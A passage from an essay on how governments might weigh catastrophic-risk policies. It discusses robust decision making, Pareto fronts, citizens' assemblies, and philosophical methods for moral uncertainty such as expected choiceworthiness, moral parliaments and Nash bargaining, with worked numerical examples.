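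Before any simulation, analysts usually fill in an XLRM matrix, which lists what the government cannot control, what it can change, how these interact, and which metrics define success. Balzer (2026) describes workshops on catastrophic risk that include this step. In the first trial, humanitarian planners, supply-chain analysts and others considered the wider effects of a nuclear strike. They proposed measures such as local stockpiles, seed banks and crops that tolerate ultraviolet light, and the organisers have been presenting the results to the British government. A second trial covered AI regulation in India. Participants worked through the scenarios by discussion, so the trials used the framing part of robust decision making but not the computer search. They suggest that people can agree on levers and metrics for such a disaster, but they don't test whether a computer search would find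 a better policy.

### Adding a citizens' assembly

The Odyssean Institute, the organisation behind those workshops, wants to combine this kind of modelling with public deliberation. *The Odyssean Process* (2023) proposes three components. Experts look for emerging risks and give structured judgements about them. Analysts explore possible policies with methods for deep uncertainty. A citizens' assembly identifies the values that the policies should serve and then decides what to recommend. The process goes through several rounds so that citizens can react to the modelling and analysts can respond to what citizens want.

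Without this much information, citizens may produce very little that a government can use. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* mentions an exercise that produced statements such as "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for not explaining the purpose of the task or the limits of language models. A front would at least show participants that more of one thing they want may mean less of another.

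When the institute presented the idea online in 2023, a commenter objected that traditional assemblies are legitimate partly because ordinary members can follow the whole process and check one another. If the result depends on statistical methods members can't check, whoever controls the model could neutralise the democratic part. The commenter suggested letting citizens oversee the modelling or giving them models from several independent teams.

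The institute replied that the public would deliberate alone first, so that the experts' findings did not shape its initial values. Citizens would then help to define what the analysts search for, learn about the limits of the models, and have the final say. This protects the public's values well, but it is a weaker safeguard against factual errors. A citizen can check that the model includes the objectives she asked for, but she can't tell whether its estimate of pandemic deaths is ten times too low. Independent teams would help to catch such errors, and they would suit the method, which is designed to compare rival models.

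Another commenter doubted that an assembly would improve decisions on such risks, and argued that public participation in British planning had often blocked building that would have benefited society. The institute answered that deciding whom to protect, and which risks to accept for the sake of other goals, is a moral question. Choosing the weights is a moral question, but that doesn't show an assembly would choose them well. In 2023 there was no trial to consult, and the institute wrote that "no one has combined all three components yet."

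A first trial began in February 2026 with foresight exercises for experts on AI risk. The Odyssean Institute later announced that the main phase, a national citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom, would finish in November. The institute was still recruiting people to model how the risks reinforce one another, and it did not mention a search for a Pareto front. The trial therefore tests expert foresight and deliberation more directly than it tests whether citizens can choose well from computed trade-offs.

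### The weighting that remains

Even a correctly computed front depends on somebody's choice of objectives. Suppose farmers point out that border checks would also keep out diseases that kill livestock. If the government adds this as a third objective, monitoring no longer dominates border checks, and they return to the front. Leaving an objective out is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, and can remove a policy from the front before the public sees it.

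Keller, Helgeson and Srikrishnan (2021), in *Climate Risk Management*, describe how a value becomes an objective. People's values lead to goals, such as sharing flood risk fairly. Analysts then need a metric, which in this case means defining fairness mathematically. The objective is to maximise or minimise that metric. Even "minimise cost" requires someone to decide which costs to include. Keller and colleagues recommend involving the people affected from the beginning, and thinking carefully about who those people are.

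The metrics in the DICE study contain value judgements of this kind. The reliability measure scores a peak of 2.1°C no better than one of 5°C. Garner and colleagues included the damages measure to represent concern for vulnerable people and places, but it is discounted at the model's own interest rate. Someone who rejects that rate can't avoid it by choosing another point on the front.

Picking a point also implies a weight, which for monitoring is between $43 billion and $250 billion per percentage point. Decision-makers still weigh the objectives, but after seeing the options. *Using a Pareto-optimal solution set to characterize trade-offs* (Garner, Reed and Keller, 2015) contrasts this with the standard model, which defines utility in advance.

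The best defence of the method is that it lets people see a political choice and challenge it. If a minister rejects vaccine factories, her opponents can say that she refused to spend $50 billion to remove 0.2 percentage points of risk, and she can answer that the money would do more good in hospitals. Few voters could argue like this about a parameter in a utility function. People may also judge better when they can see the consequences, since hardly anyone has a considered view on what a percentage point of catastrophic risk is worth in the abstract. They can choose a policy without agreeing on an exchange rate between values, which helps if no correct rate exists.

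But officials who can see the results of every weighting can more easily choose one that suits them. Fixing the weights in advance guards against this, though it may bind people to weights they regret. A government could reduce the problem by asking an assembly for rough weights, then showing it the front and publishing any changes it makes, with the reasons. The public could then see whether the assembly had learned something or given way to pressure.

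### Too many objectives

Each added objective makes it harder for one policy to dominate another. If 100 policies have random and unrelated scores, about five will be on the Pareto front with two objectives, about 28 with four, and about 94 with ten. An analyst who adds an objective for every concern the public raises may therefore rule out almost no policies, leaving people to compare nearly all of them on every objective.

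Garner and colleagues plot their four objectives on a three-dimensional chart, using colour for the fourth, and also on a row of vertical scales, with each policy drawn as a line across them. Readers can compare a handful of policies this way, but not 2,914. The number of pairwise trade-offs also rises with the number of objectives, from six with four objectives to 45 with ten.

More objectives can also make it harder for a group to agree. With two objectives, the front is a line from the cheapest option to the safest. Suppose three equal groups of voters would pay $20 billion, $100 billion and $300 billion for each percentage point of risk reduction. Monitoring beats both stockpiles and vaccine factories by two groups to one, so there is no cycle. With four objectives, voters can disagree about several trade-offs at once, and cycles like the one over the three budgets can return.

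Analysts can shorten the list by setting minimum requirements, such as at least an even chance of staying within 2°C, and hiding every policy that fails them. They can also group similar objectives, or select a few policies that represent different parts of the front. These methods make the choice easier, but they give the analyst influence over the outcome. People often favour a middle option, so an analyst who shows six policies can push them towards stronger or weaker action by choosing which extremes to include. It would be safer to let the assembly set the minimum requirements and ask for any policy the analysts left out.

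## Giving each moral view a share of the decision

An assembly that has seen a Pareto front still has to choose a point on it, and its members may hold moral views that favor opposite choices. Philosophers have studied a similar conflict within one person. Someone who isn't sure whether possible future people count morally still has to act, and more facts won't settle the question. Proposals for handling such moral uncertainty start from her credences, the probabilities she gives to different moral theories being right.

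Following the moral theory she finds most probable can lead a decision-maker to do something she thinks is probably wrong. Newberry and Ord (2021) give an example in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten slightly different versions, and 10 per cent sure of egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent, so under this rule she should act as an egoist, even though she is 90 per cent sure that doing so is wrong. She could instead pick the option most likely to be permissible, but that ignores how much is at stake under each theory.

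### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend treating doubts about morality like doubts about facts. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it, and the person picks the option with the highest average:

EC(a) = Σᵢ cᵢ × vᵢ(a)

Here cᵢ is her credence in theory *i*, and vᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* on that theory.

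Suppose a minister can fund either hospitals, which will certainly save a million lives, or a programme that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. She is 99 per cent sure that only people alive today count, and gives a 1 per cent chance to the view that everyone who might ever live counts equally. She puts the number of future lives at 10¹⁶, a low estimate that assumes humanity never leaves the Earth. Cremer and Kemp cite this estimate, though they doubt the value of multiplying such numbers by probabilities.

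| Option | Lives saved if only the living count (99%) | Lives saved if future people count (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Lower extinction risk | 8,000 | 10 billion | About 100 million |

The second option scores 100 times higher than the hospitals, although the minister is 99 per cent sure that the hospitals would do 125 times as much good. The hospitals would score higher only if her credence in the second view fell below about 1 in 10,000.

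Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many consider it a serious fault. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, are less sure. They imagine a woman who is almost certain that insects feel nothing, but who devotes her life to helping insects because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Her choice looks wrong, but as Nick Beckstead has argued, a rule that isn't fanatical must either let some tiny losses of probability outweigh any gain, however large, or rank options inconsistently from one choice to the next.

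### Comparing units between theories

The minister could add up her two columns because both count lives. If she also has some credence in an absolute ban on threatening civilians with nuclear weapons, she has to decide how many lives that wrong is equivalent to, and neither theory specifies a number. Harsanyi's weighted sum had the same gap. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that the concept is undefined even under very modest assumptions about what a moral theory is.

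One remedy is to rescale each view's scores so that its worst available option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The hospitals then score 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, and they win by 0.99 to 0.01. This seemingly technical decision about units has reversed the minister's choice.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options happen to be on the table. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example of a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count:

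| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credence in the two views and only the first three proposals, eradication wins with a rescaled score of 0.7, against 0.5 for each of the others. Adding the rat experiments stretches the first scale and shrinks the differences among the other three proposals on it. The cash proposal then beats eradication by 0.93 to 0.91, so adding a proposal that nobody should fund changes which one gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest rescaling only over the options on the Pareto front, which would leave out the rat experiments.

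### Rival views that come to agree

A low credence in the total view may understate the support for preventing extinction, because some rival views could also recommend it. The total view is additive, meaning that each life contributes its own fixed amount to the value of the world. Average utilitarianism is not additive, because it ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. Suppose ten billion people exist at wellbeing 1, and a government can either raise them all to 2 or add a trillion new people at 1.5. The total view favours adding the new people, while the average view favours raising everyone to 2, since adding the new people gives an average of just under 1.5.

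Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that this comparison leaves out everyone whom the choice doesn't affect. If *N* such lives have an average wellbeing of *c*, adding *n* lives at wellbeing *w* raises the average by

n × (w − c) ÷ (N + n)

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is close to n × (w − c) ÷ N, so doubling the number of new lives roughly doubles the gain. The average view then ranks options almost the same way as an additive view in which each life contributes w − c. In the example, if the background lives have an average wellbeing of zero, about 3.4 billion of them are enough to make the trillion new people the better option on the average view.

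The real background population is far larger if animals count. Tarsney and Thomas assume that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past lives, which they consider a very cautious estimate. They also prove similar results for several egalitarian views, which converge with additive views that give extra weight to the worse off.

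One might reply that a mouse should count for less than a person. Weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons cuts the background to about 10¹³. That is still a thousand times the present human population but much smaller than a future of 10¹⁶ lives, so the value of the future would no longer grow in proportion to its size. Another reply is to average only over lives that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that we should want to make the whole world better, and they show that two people who average this way at different times can end up with a result they both consider worse than another they could have had.

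The result only partly solves the minister's problem because it doesn't cover person-affecting views, which give no weight to creating happy people, regardless of how many mice have lived.

### A parliament inside one head

Nick Bostrom proposed a different approach in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide. A theory with 1 per cent of her credence gets one delegate in a hundred, however many lives are at stake according to that theory.

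If the option with the most votes won, 51 delegates for one theory could ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore favour proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Suppose 60 delegates want to spend a budget on vaccines and 40 want to spend it on preventing nuclear war. Each side scores its own plan 1, the other side's plan 0, and a joint plan 0.8. Without a deal, the lottery is worth 0.6 to the first side and 0.4 to the second, so both do better by voting for the joint plan. If the first side had 90 delegates, it would accept only a joint plan that it scored above 0.9.

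A real lottery, however, could select an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. This can work indefinitely with imaginary delegates, but members of a real parliament would soon notice that no lottery was held, and the majority would stop making concessions.

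The parliament can choose compromises that would never have the highest expected choiceworthiness, such as the border checks in the case where a court had banned monitoring. Delegates can agree on such compromises because each side fears losing the lottery. But the parliament can also produce cycles like the one over the three budgets, and its recommendations depend on negotiating rules that nobody has fully worked out. Newberry and Ord admit that completing the design may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

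### Bargaining over $100 million

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise by borrowing a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It selects the option that maximises the weighted Nash product:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ is the option's value on theory *i*, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the disagreement point's value on that theory. The disagreement point is what happens if there is no deal. An option is eligible only if no theory ranks it below that point.

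Suppose $100 million must be divided among three views with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and under each view only the money spent on its own cause has value. If no cause gets any money without a deal, the task is to maximise x^0.5 × y^0.3 × z^0.2, where *x*, *y* and *z* are the amounts in millions of dollars and add up to 100. An extra dollar raises the logarithm of this product in proportion to 0.5/x, 0.3/y or 0.2/z, depending on which cause receives it. These three ratios must be equal at the best division, since otherwise moving a dollar from one cause to another would raise the product. The causes therefore get $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

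| Method | First cause | Second cause | Third cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, no money without a deal | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Nash, first cause gets $40m without a deal | $70m | $18m | $12m |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, third view's stakes ten times higher | $0 | $0 | $100m |

In the last row, a million dollars is worth 0.5 on the first cause, 0.3 on the second and 0.2 × 10 = 2 on the third, so the third receives all the money. Under the Nash rule, multiplying the third view's values by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every division, so the best division doesn't change. The rule therefore needs no exchange rate between theories.

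The Nash rule needs a disagreement point instead, and the second row shows how much the choice of that point matters. If an existing law guarantees the first cause $40 million, only the other $60 million is open to bargaining. When one person is weighing several moral theories, no fact determines what would happen if bargaining between them failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, the average result of a lottery between the options the theories rank highest, and doing nothing. If the disagreement point is badly chosen, even the Nash rule can let a theory with 1 per cent of the credence determine the decision.

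Grouping the same choices differently can also change the result. In another of their examples, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in two theories. One slightly favours killing and strongly favours giving the money to reducing extinction risk. The other slightly favours helping the homeless and is strongly against killing. If she takes the two decisions separately, under the rule she tosses a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average on either theory. If she takes them together, she can follow each theory on the choice it treats as more important. She lets the two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 out of 10 on both theories.

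Newberry and Ord find that bundling more decisions together in their moral parliament allows better deals, but that nobody could negotiate every future decision at once. A government would face the same dilemma when deciding whether ministries should bargain over separate budgets or a single one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also criticise the rule for treating a division of the $100 million as no better than a lottery that gives all of it to one cause, with chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. People who like to divide their donations would rarely be as happy with the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better overall, though someone who thinks fanaticism intolerable could reasonably disagree. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in something like proportion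 to their credences, although earlier theories of moral uncertainty didn't support doing so.

### A working parliament

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built an online tool that lets donors compare these methods. The user fills a parliament with worldviews. Each worldview has an attitude to risk and a set of scores from 0 to 1 for how much things such as fish, future people or justice matter. The tool also describes 19 hypothetical charitable projects by whom they help, how much good they would do if they succeeded, and how likely they are to fail or backfire. It then calculates how strongly each worldview supports each project and divides a budget using the method the user selects.

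In one test, the researchers based the seats on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, so that about two-thirds went to various kinds of utilitarian. The parliament could fund nine projects on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk:

| Method | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|
| Follow the view with the most seats | Mainly catastrophic risk |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
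| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture of causes |
| Nash bargaining | The widest mixture |

The seats were the same every time, so the differences came from the method. Someone who adopts a parliament to avoid imposing her own values still has to choose a method, and here that choice determined whether most causes got any money.

Nash bargaining spreads the budget more because of the disagreement point than because of negotiation. According to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, each worldview spends its own share of the budget if there is no deal, and deals are fairly rare. Two worldviews will usually pool their money only for a project that each considers at least half as good as its own favourite.

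The method mattered less when the projects were more alike. In Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, six views from medical ethics had equal seats in a parliament that divided money for infectious disease. Expected choiceworthiness gave slightly more than half to vaccine projects, and two voting methods also chose vaccine outreach. A rule that protects the least satisfied view moved money towards antiviral drugs. Changing how the seats were divided altered the results less than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that every project would do about the same amount of good if it succeeded, so no project could dominate because of enormous stakes.

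Neither test shows what a real government should fund, because the projects are invented and the researchers chose the scores, which they found hard to agree on. In another trial, one project on existential risk became a favourite under both expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining only after the researchers multiplied its assumed benefits by ten.

### From one person to a society

Suppose two countries have parliaments that each give 90 seats to view A and 10 to view B. In the first, every citizen is 90 per cent sure of A and 10 per cent sure of B. In the second, 90 per cent of citizens are certain of A and the rest are certain of B. If the government always acts on A, nobody in the first country has much to complain about, but in the second the same tenth of the population helps pay for every policy and never gets its way. Losing may wrong a person but not a theory, so the case for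 sharing out decisions is stronger in a divided society than for a single person unsure which view is right, which is the situation philosophers designed the method for.

A society also has to decide how many seats each moral view gets. It could allocate them according to the average credence that experts in ethics give each view, or in proportion to the number of citizens who support it.

| | Seats from experts' credences | Seats from citizens' support |
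|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Depends on a mandate from elsewhere | Each citizen has an equal say |
| Strategic behaviour | A few experts can inflate their credences | Factions can exaggerate, threaten or hold out |
| Abhorrent views | Experts can give them almost no seats | They get seats if they have supporters |

Experts' credences are at least estimates of the right quantity, the chance that a view is true. Philosophers have usually thought about more of the objections than the rest of us have. But Dahl's argument against guardianship applies to philosophers too, so a panel of them would need a mandate from a legislature that could dismiss the panel.

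Weighting moral views by how many citizens hold them gives everyone an equal part, but a view held by 30 per cent of people doesn't necessarily have a 30 per cent chance of being right. Public support is therefore a poor input for expected choiceworthiness. If shares of the electorate replaced the minister's credences, the 1 per cent who count all future lives would decide the whole budget because they see such large stakes. Within one person's reasoning, this kind of dominance is a puzzle about rationality, but in a country it is rule by a tiny minority, which is hard to reconcile with any theory on which citizens should take part as equals. Dividing the money in proportion to support avoids this, because a group's share depends only on its size.

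People can also misstate their moral views to gain influence over the decision. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Rethink Priorities quote, dismisses tactical voting as a problem for moral uncertainty because "theories are not agents" and can't hide their rankings. That reasoning doesn't apply to citizens. Under expected choiceworthiness, any group could gain by claiming that its cause matters a thousand times more than it believes. Experts would be similarly tempted to report 99 per cent credence in a view they consider only probable, and on a small panel one such exaggeration would move the average noticeably.

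The Nash rule resists exaggerated stakes but rewards threats. Suppose the third group in the $100 million example can wreck an existing programme worth $20 million to the first group, and threatens to do so if talks fail. The first group now has more to lose from disagreement, so the rule gives the three groups $40, $36 and $24 million respectively. The third group gains $4 million from its threat, and the second gains $6 million without making one. A society that used this rule would have to fix the disagreement point by law, so that no group could make it worse for the others.

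Abhorrent views cause more trouble for a society than for an individual, who can give them no credence. Suppose 1 per cent of citizens think every future life good and 2 per cent think every future life equally bad, because they believe existence is mostly suffering. If seats were allocated by support, the minister's programme to reduce extinction risk would score about minus 100 million on expected choiceworthiness, which would favour raising the risk. If failure to agree meant that the government took no precautions, Nash bargaining would give the 2 per cent a veto, because they would prefer no precautions to any deal that made extinction less likely.

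Experts could exclude repellent moral views by giving them tiny credences, though under expected choiceworthiness these would have to be extremely small. It would be better to limit which policies can be chosen than which views count. Besides protecting the rights that any public choice of weights would need, a constitution could forbid policies that aim to kill people and make a basic level of protection the default if negotiations fail. Citizens with repellent views would keep their share of influence over the remaining lawful choices, and no official would have to decide whose moral views qualify for a share.

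By these tests, citizens' support is the better basis for allocating seats when the decision binds everyone. Philosophers would then give evidence to the parliament instead of filling its seats. The method works best for money, which can be divided in proportion to each view's support. A government can't divide a decision to run a dangerous experiment or use nuclear weapons that way. A minority can get its share of such decisions only by trading, for example by accepting the experiment in return for stricter limits on the nuclear arsenal. The people exposed to the experiment's risk may not be the ones who wanted those limits.
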